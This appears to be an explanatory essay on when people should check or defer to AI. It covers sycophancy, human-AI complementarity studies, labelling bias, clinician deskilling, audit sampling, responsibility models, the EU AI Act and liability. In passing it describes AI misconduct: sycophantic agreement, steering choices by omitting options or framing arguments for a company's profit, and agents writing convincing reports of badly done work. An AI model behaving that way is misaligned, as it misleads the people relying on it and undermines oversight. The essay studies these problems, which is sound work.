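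Sycophancy makes an AI's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose a physician is 70% sure of a diagnosis and tells an AI what she thinks. If the AI would agree 90% of the time when she is right and 10% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should make her about 95% sure. If it is sycophantic, and would agree 95% of the time when she is right and 60% of the time when she is wrong, its agreement should make her only about 79% sure. The sycophantic AI's disagreement is much stronger evidence than its agreement, and should lower her confidence to about 23%. She can partly avoid this problem by asking for the AI's diagnosis before giving her own. A test in which the AI never saw the user's opinion would not reveal the problem.

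An AI can also influence a decision without recommending anything. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system which proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority over a decision that a manager still formally makes. A manager who carefully compares three suppliers may never learn that the AI left out a fourth. Counting how often she overrides the AI would not reveal this influence.

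People may also misjudge how closely an AI's aims match theirs. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports experimental evidence that people project human preferences, and their own, onto AI systems. It also models someone who can either make the effort to understand a decision or hand it to the AI. If she wrongly believes the AI would choose as she would, she may hand over decisions that she should have worked to understand.

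Park and colleagues studied how people choose between AI advisers that match their values in different ways. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended the party because it would show care for the friend. The second also recommended it, but because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

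When asked which adviser they would consult about a similar dilemma, participants chose the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision 40% of the time, the one that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value alternatives grounded in what they care about. That would be sensible, because an adviser with the same values who reaches a different conclusion may have noticed something they missed. But the researchers inferred each person's favoured decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the option that they had classified as going against that person's values.

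The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and no adviser was clearly the favourite. Participants refused all three advisers 12% of the time when they would only consult one, 27% when the adviser would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The consulting and acting questions concerned the same six tasks, so differences between tasks can't explain the gap between 12% and 38%. The choices were hypothetical, but the caution seems reasonable. Dessein's argument for handing over a decision depends on the expert knowing more than the decision maker, and nothing in the dilemmas showed that these advisers did.

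The popularity of the third adviser also shows how a company could steer people. That adviser used a person's own values to argue for the option those values seemed to count against, and an AI could do the same for whichever option made its owner the most money. For the study, the researchers had a language model write four replies to each dilemma, one for each combination of option and value. Because a model can write all four on request, the reasons it gives are weak evidence of how it reached its recommendation.

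## When the AI is more accurate than the people who check it

When an AI is better at a task than its user, she has to decide whether to check its work, even if it serves her ends. Her checks can raise its accuracy by at most its error rate, which is ten percentage points for an AI that is 90% accurate and one point for an AI that is 99% accurate. To find out how much of that gain people achieve, researchers have to measure the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

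### What people add on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons across 106 experiments on people working with AI from January 2020 to June 2023. It measured each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores in standard deviations. People with an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

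The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of two tasks on which the AI was 73% accurate. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

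Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. But the same split would appear if people adjusted too little to every aid, as many did in the signal detection experiments. The radiologist who shifted her threshold only half as far as she should did worse than the AI alone, both when it was 90% accurate and when it was 99% accurate. With a 70% accurate AI, she would reach 82%, which is better than the AI alone and better than the 80% she gets without it.

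The experiments varied so much that the average can't predict what will happen in a particular workplace. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results provide little evidence about other ways of dividing the work. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that a person who lowers average accuracy may still be worth including if she prevents rare but very serious errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023, so the loss may have been shrinking.

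Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though other differences between the experiments could explain this.

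Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance on its own. For the rest, nobody can tell whether adding a person made the results better or worse than the AI's alone.

People may still know things that a more accurate AI misses. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* with 3,957 questions, many of them about AI behaviour, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. The most common answer among three people answering without help was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

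No method the researchers tried came close to this. They tested 260 combinations of question sets, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even the selection rule that worked best on the test questions for each combination was, on average, 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone. Showing people the AI's suggestions also made them less useful as a check. When Sonnet offered three possible answers, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong, although it rose by 7.3 points on those Sonnet got right.

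Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which AI models scored below 70%, so people probably have less to add on ordinary tasks. In the model by Amin and colleagues, the best policy is to leave the person out once the AI is able enough, and the AI reaches that point sooner when its information overlaps more with the person's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that researchers have not yet identified the tasks on which human judgement adds value beyond the strongest models.

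### When people supply the right answers

All these comparisons need a ground truth, the answers that researchers treat as correct. It often comes from people, such as the panel of five radiologists in the trial with 227 participants. If an AI becomes more accurate than the people who supply the answers, researchers will count some of its right answers as errors.

Suppose experts label 1,000 scans as showing a tumour or not, and get 950 right. An AI gets 980 right, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. It will agree with the experts on about 932 scans, so if their labels are used as the answer key, it will appear 93.2% accurate. Of the 68 answers marked wrong, 49 are right. Now suppose a radiologist also gets 950 right, but trained in the same way as the experts and shares 40 of their 50 errors. She will agree with them on 980 scans and appear 98% accurate. A researcher who relied on these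 scores would advise her to trust her own judgement over the AI's, although she would make 20 errors instead of 50 if she always deferred to it.

An AI's score can also be too high if the experts saw its output before they labelled the scans. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the experts 95%, again with unrelated errors. If the experts labelled the scans independently, the AI would agree with them 86% of the time. If they copied its answer on half of the scans, its score would rise to 93%, even though the AI was no better and the labels were less accurate.

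The best remedy is a ground truth that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the scan, such as a biopsy. If that is too expensive for every case, researchers can use it only where the AI and the experts disagree. In the first example, they would check 68 scans instead of 1,000 and correct 49 of the 50 wrong labels. But some questions have no answer beyond what people think. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) argues that people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. An AI might still predict what most people prefer better than any one person can.

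*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the choice of labels can matter. The researchers asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI and once without, four weeks apart. The X-rays came from a public collection whose labels the researchers had also used to train the AI. Against those labels, the students scored 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it.

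A radiologist and two trainees also graded the X-rays, without seeing the collection's labels or the AI's output. They judged 23 of the 50 too ambiguous to call healthy or diseased. On the other 27, the students improved only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a change that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the original improvement had come from the ambiguous X-rays, where students switched to the collection's answer 116 times and away from it 26 times after seeing the AI's output. The students may therefore have learned from the AI how the collection labels ambiguous X-rays more than how to recognise disease.

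The new labels also changed when students seemed to rely on the AI too much. On three X-rays, the AI had reported disease, the collection's label was "healthy", and the panel agreed with the AI. Students had accepted the AI's answer 101 times on these X-rays, and those acceptances now counted as appropriate reliance instead of over-reliance. On two other X-rays, 51 acceptances changed from appropriate reliance to over-reliance.

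A count of over-reliance depends on the labels, since the students' decisions were the same under both sets. The panel's labels are not necessarily more correct than the collection's, because the panel's members often disagreed with one another. The AI was also only 70% accurate by design, so the study did not test an AI that was more accurate than the people who labelled its data.

### Losing the skill to check

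Deferring to an AI can also change how well people check it. The earlier AI errs once in 100 outputs, and each error costs $2,000. A practised reviewer who catches half of these errors saves $10 per check on average. If each check costs $12, she is right to accept every output unchecked.

After a year of this, she is out of practice and catches only 30% of errors. She loses nothing at first, because she wasn't checking anyway. But if a software update makes the AI wrong once in every 20 outputs, every output is worth checking, and each of her checks is now worth $30 instead of $50. Each of her earlier decisions to accept the output was reasonable, but together they made her worse at catching errors. They also made deference look more justified, since checking an output from the original AI would now be worth only $6.

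Practice can be cheap insurance against the AI becoming unavailable or less accurate. If the hospital has 10,000 outputs a year and the reviewer checks 500 to stay in practice, the checks cost $1,000 a year more than they save. In a month when the AI errs once in 20 outputs, an unpractised reviewer would cost the hospital about $16,700 more than a practised one. If 500 checks are enough to preserve her skill, practice pays for itself if such a month comes more often than about once every 17 years. If the AI will always be available and never get worse, practice isn't worth the cost.

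*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors at four Polish clinics lost skill after they began using AI. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the clinics introduced the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

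Something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been busier, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. On days with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already harmed. But we would also expect a drop on both kinds of day if the patients or the workload had changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that the AI alone was responsible.

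In a published reply, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that even a real drop need not be a reason to give up the AI. Doctors may practise less at what it does reliably and pay more attention to other things, such as examining the whole lining of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation", and think it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular work with the AI switched off, and separate measurements of doctors' performance with and without it. In an answer printed with that reply, the original researchers describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses, not a definitive result.

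The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' skills. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

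| | Before the AI | With the AI | After the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the original odds. The Polish study's estimate of 0.69 for adenomas lies outside this range, so a lasting loss of that size seems unlikely in this group. The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, but there is no clear sign that they learned from it.

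Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Regular use might make people less attentive whenever the AI is off, and the effect might fade once they know the AI is gone. If so, a hospital should worry more about a sudden failure than about a planned return to unaided work. But neither study measured how well doctors caught the AI's mistakes, the skill a reviewer needs. Someone could remain good at finding polyps unaided and still stop questioning the AI when it marks nothing.

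### Auditing instead of reviewing everything

If the hospital chose the 500 practice checks at random, they would also serve as an audit, which estimates how often the AI errs across all its outputs.

An audit can be worth doing even when each check costs more than it gains. Suppose a hospital is 90% sure that a new AI errs once in 200 outputs, but sees a 10% chance that it errs once in 20. A check by a practised reviewer is worth $5 at the lower error rate and $50 at the higher one, or $9.50 on average. If each check costs $12, accepting every output seems to be the best policy.

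The hospital could instead check 200 outputs at random and, if it finds at least three errors, review every output after that. The audit costs $500 more than it saves by catching errors. A bad AI would fail it 88% of the time and a good one 1.4% of the time. If the AI is bad, reviewing later outputs gains the hospital $38 per output after costs.

| Policy for 10,000 outputs | Expected gain compared with accepting them all |
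|---|---|
| Check every output | −$25,000 |
| Audit 200, then decide | +$31,300 |

The audit does better because its findings affect the other 9,800 outputs. Someone who judged each check separately would leave out this benefit and never do the audit.

This calculation assumes that the reviewer never marks a right answer wrong. If the AI is more accurate than she is, that may be far from true. A reviewer who wrongly disputes one good output in 50 would report about four errors in a sample of 200 even if the AI had made none, and the hospital would start reviewing every output unnecessarily. The hospital should settle disputed cases with better evidence, such as a biopsy or a panel that doesn't know which answer came from the AI. This is practical for the handful of disputes in a sample, though it wouldn't be for 10,000 cases.

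A hospital could check only the outputs that the AI or another system flags as doubtful. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, the flagged tenth contains half of all errors, and the reviewer catches half of the errors she looks at. She would catch 25 errors by checking the 1,000 flagged outputs, compared with 50 by checking all 10,000. The hospital could also mix in test cases whose answers it already knows.

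| What the reviewer checks | Number of checks | Errors caught on average | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 10,000 | 50 | Error rate, if it knows how many errors she misses |
| A random sample | 200 | 1 | A rough error rate, with the same condition |
| Flagged outputs | 1,000 | 25 | Error rate among flagged outputs only |
| Added cases with known answers | 200 | 0 | How often she and the AI are right on those cases |

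Checking flagged outputs catches the most errors per check. But if nobody checks the rest, the hospital can't discover the 50 errors among them or notice if the flags stop working. Checking a small random sample of the unflagged outputs would help show what the flags miss. The AI's own confidence may also be a weak basis for flagging. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

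Testing a reviewer on cases with known answers can show how many errors she misses, which she can't learn from her own reviews. These tests are especially useful if the answers come from later events, such as a tumour that appeared a year after the scan. If the answers come only from what experts could agree on at the time, the test may leave out the difficult cases where the AI is most likely to be better than people.

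### Work that takes an agent hours

A radiologist can at least look at the same scan as the AI. But when an AI agent works for hours, it may produce a result that nobody can judge without repeating much of the work. For example, AI agents did most of the research for *AutoAnalysis*. They screened 15,495 records, selected 420 papers and extracted the numbers. A reader can't tell whether the final figure of −0.35 is right just by looking at it.

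Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers themselves at each of three stages, and had a model from a different developer do the same. The second model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions about full papers, and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose numbers it checked. These checks are useful, but the samples are small. Even if the second model catches every mistake, finding none in 30 papers is compatible with mistakes in up to 9.5% of the 420 papers, or about 40.

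Wrongly rejected papers are even harder to find. The agents rejected about 13,000 records at the first stage. If one in 100 of those rejections was a mistake, the analysis lost about 130 papers that deserved a closer look. At that rate, a random sample of 30 screening decisions, about 25 of them rejections, would contain no mistaken rejections 78% of the time. The researchers call their reviews a sanity check and say larger independent audits are needed. They also warn that models from different developers may make similar errors. *Human-AI Complementarity* gives this kind of checking as one reason to keep people involved, since developers may need human judgements to evaluate AI raters even after AI has taken over the rating.

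Sampling is also better at measuring an agent's general reliability than at showing that a particular piece of work is correct. If a task has 50 steps and the agent gets exactly one wrong, someone who checks five steps at random will find the mistake only 10% of the time. Over hundreds of tasks, the same checks would give a good estimate of how often the agent gets a step wrong.

Researchers therefore have to use indirect tests to show that an agent is better than people at long tasks. They can give it tasks of similar length whose answers they already know, or wait to see whether its predictions come true. For *AutoAnalysis*, they could compare the numbers the agents extract from the papers in the 2024 analysis with the figures that people recorded. The similarity between the two averages can't replace this test, because the averages come from different studies.

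Long tests are expensive, so there will usually be few. An agent that passes 20 out of 20 could still fail up to 14% of the time. It may still be rational for a user to defer to it if she would fail more often or couldn't do the work at all. But she should base that decision on the test results, not on how convincing the agent's report seems. Shi and colleagues warn that training on poor human judgements can reward behaviour that "looks good" without being good, and an agent trained this way could write a convincing report about work it had done badly.

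Checking an agent's plan before the agent starts is easier than judging hours of finished work, and can prevent harm rather than find it afterwards. But AI help can make people worse at checking plans too. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, people recognised 89.7% of unsafe agent plans without help, and 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of AI assistance.

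## Responsibility and legal duties of a person who defers

The argument for deference depends on the assumption that the radiologist should choose the policy with the best expected results. Suppose her hospital tells patients that a radiologist reads every scan. If she signs reports without opening the images because the AI is more accurate than she is, her patients may get better diagnoses, but she has helped to deceive them and so failed in a duty. We could count the deception as one of the harms of deferring, but then the AI's accuracy alone would no longer determine what it is rational for her to do.

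The hospital could remove this duty by telling patients the truth. It can't so easily remove a duty to explain a diagnosis or a legal requirement that a person be able to change it. If a patient is harmed, someone may also have to answer for it, which raises the question of how responsible a person who defers is for the decision.

### Measuring a person's share of the decision

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility. Role responsibility covers the duties a person has accepted, and causal responsibility is her contribution to the outcome. Legal and moral responsibility concern liability and blame. Their model measures only causal responsibility, as the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from the person rather than the machine.

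The model uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain you are about something before you find it out. If an answer is "tumour" with probability p and "clear" otherwise, then

entropy = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for an answer you can predict with certainty. When the person makes the final decision,

responsibility = entropy of her decisions once you know the AI's outputs ÷ entropy of her decisions before you know them

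Suppose half of the scans contain a tumour, so that her decisions are evenly split and have an entropy of 1. If she always defers, anyone who knows the AI's output can predict her decision, and her responsibility is 0. If she follows the best rule for overriding a 90% accurate AI, she overrides it on 4.6% of scans. The remaining entropy is 0.27, so her responsibility is 27%. With a 99% accurate AI, she should override it about once in 2,100 scans, and her responsibility falls to 0.6%.

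Douer and Meyer prove that a rational person's share of responsibility always shrinks as the machine gets better at telling the two kinds of case apart, provided that she and the machine's designers want the same things and that she and the machine have independent evidence. In their numerical example, her share is below 20% once the machine's discriminability (d′) is more than double hers, and close to zero once it is more than triple. They conclude that requiring a human "in the loop" doesn't ensure that the human makes any real difference.

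### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model with 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory inspectors who had to reject defective items, which tended to be longer than intact ones. A red or green light showed a machine's classification of each item. The lengths were easy to tell apart for half of the students and hard for the rest, and every student worked with both a good machine and a poor one.

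The table compares the share the model predicts for a rational person with the share the researchers calculated from the students' decisions. The last column shows how much the students felt they had contributed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Accuracy of student alone | Accuracy of machine alone | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 69% | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
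| 69% | 87% | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 87% | 69% | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 87% | 87% | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The largest gap is in the second row, where weak inspectors had a good machine. They should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%. The extra responsibility did not help, because these students were worse than the machine at telling defective items from intact ones and would have done better to copy its classifications. The experiments with coloured dots showed the same automation neglect.

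A second experiment gave 30 weak inspectors two machines with equal discriminability. One was set to weigh errors as the students did. The other was set to avoid passing defective items so strongly that it flagged about 80% of all items, and only half of its flags were right. The model predicts that a rational inspector's share will rise from 12% with the first machine to 73% with the second. The measured shares were 43% and 85%. A person can therefore have good reason to contribute more when the machine's designers have different priorities from hers, even if she is much worse at the task than the machine.

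Students' feelings closely followed their measured contributions, but most of the questions about feelings asked how much they had relied on the machine. Douer and Meyer also asked whether a human using the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Weak inspectors with the good machine gave this an average of 4.3 out of 7, although they rated their own contribution at only 2.5. Douer and Meyer rescaled both sets of answers before comparing them, which removes any difference in level. The two questions were worded differently, so the raw gap is only suggestive, but these students may have thought that someone can remain responsible for a decision while contributing little to it.

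### Whether responsibility follows contribution

Douer and Meyer warn that holding a person responsible for a machine's errors may expose her to unjustified liability and self-blame. They call such people "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame when a system fails. They assume that someone who contributed little deserves little blame, but the formula can give odd results when used to assign blame.

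| What the radiologist does | Share with a 90% accurate AI | Share with a 99% accurate AI |
|---|---|---|
| Always defers | 0% | 0% |
| Overrides by the best rule | 27% | 0.6% |
| Reads every image and never sees the AI's output | 83% | 73% |
| Tosses a coin | 100% | 100% |

The formula measures how far a radiologist's decisions vary independently of the AI's, and careful judgement is only one source of such variation. A radiologist who tosses a coin is assigned full responsibility under the formula because nobody can predict her answers from the AI's. A radiologist who has never seen the AI's output is assigned a share of responsibility below 100%, even though she makes every decision herself, because she and the AI both tend to be right and so tend to agree.

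Someone can also be to blame because she contributed nothing. If a night guard sleeps through a burglary, his employer won't excuse him for having had no effect on it, because his job was to prevent burglaries. The radiologist who always defers chose that policy. If she adopted it without asking whether anyone had tested the AI on scans like hers, she is responsible for that omission, no matter how predictable her later decisions are.

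The guard could have stayed awake, but some overseers have no such option. Douer and Meyer's main example is an autonomous weapon, and in their second paper they cite the case of an operator who sits in an isolated room and presses a button to authorise fire whenever a light comes on. He has no information with which to judge any target. We might blame him for taking the job, but it makes little sense to blame him for failing to notice that a target was a civilian.

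The theoretical share is therefore more useful for judging a job than the person who does it. If a rational overseer would contribute 12%, an employer who demands much more from her would make decisions worse, and one who blames her for every error expects something she can't do. Douer and Meyer say that their measures are averages over many cases and don't evaluate responsibility for a single past event, which is what a court usually has to decide.

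### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that includes systems for hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Its provider, usually the company that developed it, must supply it in a way that keeps overseers aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse any output.

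None of this forbids a radiologist from deferring. The duties in Article 14 fall on providers, and a separate article requires deployers, such as hospitals, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act requires an actual check in one area, remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement if it would be disproportionate.

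These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Stand-alone systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates. The law firm's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the amendments became law, put medical devices in the later group.

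### Over-relying by which standard

"Automatically relying" describes how a person decides, whatever the result, but "over-relying" presupposes a standard for how much reliance is right, and Article 14 doesn't give one. The 90% accurate AI gets 100 of 1,000 scans wrong. By the correctness standard, a radiologist who always defers to it over-relies on the 60 of these that she would have got right alone. By the payoff standard, she doesn't over-rely at all if she has no way to pick out its errors. The payoff standard seems to fit Article 14 best, since the article's stated aim is to reduce risks. But an overseer who wrongly rejects good advice also defeats that aim, and the article mentions only the mistake of relying too much.

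Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. They suggest one could read this choice as a decision to tolerate some human error for the sake of human autonomy. They also warn that a provider might comply by encouraging overseers to doubt the system, and that overseers would then overrule it too often. Those errors would harm the deployer and the people whose cases the overseers got wrong.

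They doubt that anyone could easily prove a violation. One decision rarely shows that a person was biased, and they argue that calling a decision biased requires knowing the true, unbiased outcome, which may not exist. In their example, ten men and ten women apply for a job, and an AI selects four men and three women for interview. The AI's provider defines a result as unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result is unfair by this definition. But the employer's overseer may reasonably judge it fair, and EU non-discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio. If the overseer accepts the AI's list, there is no agreed correct answer that would show she made an error.

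This is a serious problem for proving over-reliance, but less so for proving automatic reliance. If records show that she approved 200 lists in ten minutes, she can't have considered them properly, whatever the right lists were. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check time stamps for signs of inattention. But such records wouldn't show that she would have done better by taking longer.

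Laux and Ruschemeier also ask whether the AI Act should require providers to reduce automation bias instead of only making people aware of it. They argue that a warning notice isn't enough even now, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But researchers still disagree about what causes the bias and how it interacts with people's tendency to distrust algorithms. They therefore propose that the technical standards that accompany the Act should refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. The standards would then cover all the relevant biases, and ideally bind deployers as well as providers, since deployers control workload and training. This seems better than directly requiring providers to reduce reliance, which they could do by making people reject good advice.

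Deference can also change how the law classifies a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that, since the Court of Justice's ruling on the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, a decision can count as automated if it rests decisively on an automated score, even if a person could have decided otherwise. A loan officer who always accepts the AI's score might be making the best decisions available to him and still put his bank in breach of Article 22, unless an exception such as the customer's consent applies.

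### Oversight that legitimises a bad system

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. People are generally poor at the oversight these policies require, so assigning someone to watch a flawed algorithm doesn't correct its flaws. But having an overseer reassures the public and makes the algorithm easier to adopt. When the algorithm fails, officials can blame the overseer instead of the agency that chose it.

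The bail study supports the first step, since an estimated 90% of judges made worse decisions than the algorithm they could overrule. But Green's argument matters most when the algorithm is flawed, and the study doesn't show that this one was. If an algorithm relies on false records about defendants, a judge who sees only those records can't correct it, and her signature makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

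Green proposes that institutions, rather than individuals, oversee algorithms. According to the summary in *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an institution would have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, and the plan would then need democratic review and approval. The decision about whether to defer would therefore be made by people who have time to examine the AI's record. Responsibility would also fall on people who can refuse to buy the system, which a radiologist using it usually cannot do.

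Defenders of human oversight can reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. A person who loses a loan or a job may want to contest the decision, hear the reasons for it and know who is accountable. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that oversight under Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that both it and Article 22 aim to make human intervention possible. These are good reasons to involve people, but few of them require a person to second-guess every output in advance.

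To contest a decision, for example, people mostly need someone who will hear their objection afterwards. Suppose an AI rejects 1,000 loan applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and 60 of those 100 appeal, along with 60 of the other 900. Half of the 120 appeals are then justified, whereas only one in ten of all the rejections is wrong. Applicants can also give the loan officer information that the AI didn't have. The officer can defer to the AI on ordinary cases and still give people a real chance to change the result, provided that he has the authority to overturn it and doesn't simply defer again on appeal.

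A person who defers has more difficulty explaining the decision. A radiologist who accepted the AI's answer without reading the scan can truthfully tell a patient that the system has a better record than she does. That explains why she deferred, but not what in the scan suggests a tumour, and it gives the patient nothing specific to challenge. If she owes the patient an explanation based on the scan, she has to look at it, even if looking never changes her decision and so contributes nothing by Douer and Meyer's measure.

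A hospital can be accountable for errors without having a radiologist decide each case. It can publicly take responsibility for its rule on deferring to AI, compensate patients whom the rule harms, and answer for its choice of AI. If it instead makes a radiologist responsible when she had only two seconds per scan, it blames someone who couldn't have prevented the error.

### How jurors judge doctors who follow or reject AI

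A doctor who defers to an AI may still have to defend herself to a jury after a patient is harmed. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to assess a physician whose treatment had injured a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician had accepted or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, physicians who accepted the advice faced less risk of liability than those who rejected it. Physicians who rejected a recommendation of non-standard care and gave standard care instead did not get similar protection.

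In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants read about a patient suing a radiologist over a missed diagnosis. In a case of bleeding in the brain, 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found the abnormality, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. In a cancer case, the figures were 79% and 64%. Participants tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they also learned how often the AI was wrong. They were responding to short written cases, so actual juries, which hear evidence and deliberate, might decide differently.

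Judgements like these can make it rational for a radiologist to accept advice that she should reject. Suppose the AI flags a scan and, taking the flag into account, she puts the chance of a tumour at 0.5%. At the earlier costs of $200,000 for a missed tumour and $2,000 for a needless follow-up, the expected cost is $1,000 if she clears the patient and $1,990 if she orders a follow-up, so she should clear the patient. But if missing a flagged tumour would cost her $50,000 in damages and lost reputation, and a needless follow-up would cost her nothing, her own expected cost is $250 if she clears the patient and zero if she orders the follow-up, so she is better off ordering it.

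Liability can also make it rational to reject good advice. Suppose an AI recommends an unusual treatment that seriously injures 40 patients in 1,000, while the standard treatment injures 60. If a doctor expects courts to hold her liable for half of the injuries from the unusual treatment but only a fifth of those from the standard one, she faces 20 successful claims with the first and 12 with the second. This gives her a reason to override the AI, although 20 more patients per 1,000 will be injured. The results from Tobia and colleagues suggest that jurors may not favour standard care this strongly, but a doctor who believes they do will act the same way.

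In both examples the doctor's choice is rational by the payoff standard if we count her own losses, but it fails her patients. Telling her about automation bias wouldn't help, because she hasn't misjudged the AI. She has reason to practise defensively partly because a jury sees only the cases that went wrong. If the radiologist dismisses 200 flags like the one in the example, she will be right about 199 of them, and the only one likely to reach a court is the tumour she missed. She would have less reason to practise defensively if the court asked whether her policy was reasonable, given what she knew about the AI and the scan. A hospital could also pay claims that arise from a deference rule it has tested and adopted, so that she doesn't have to choose between her patients' interests and her own.
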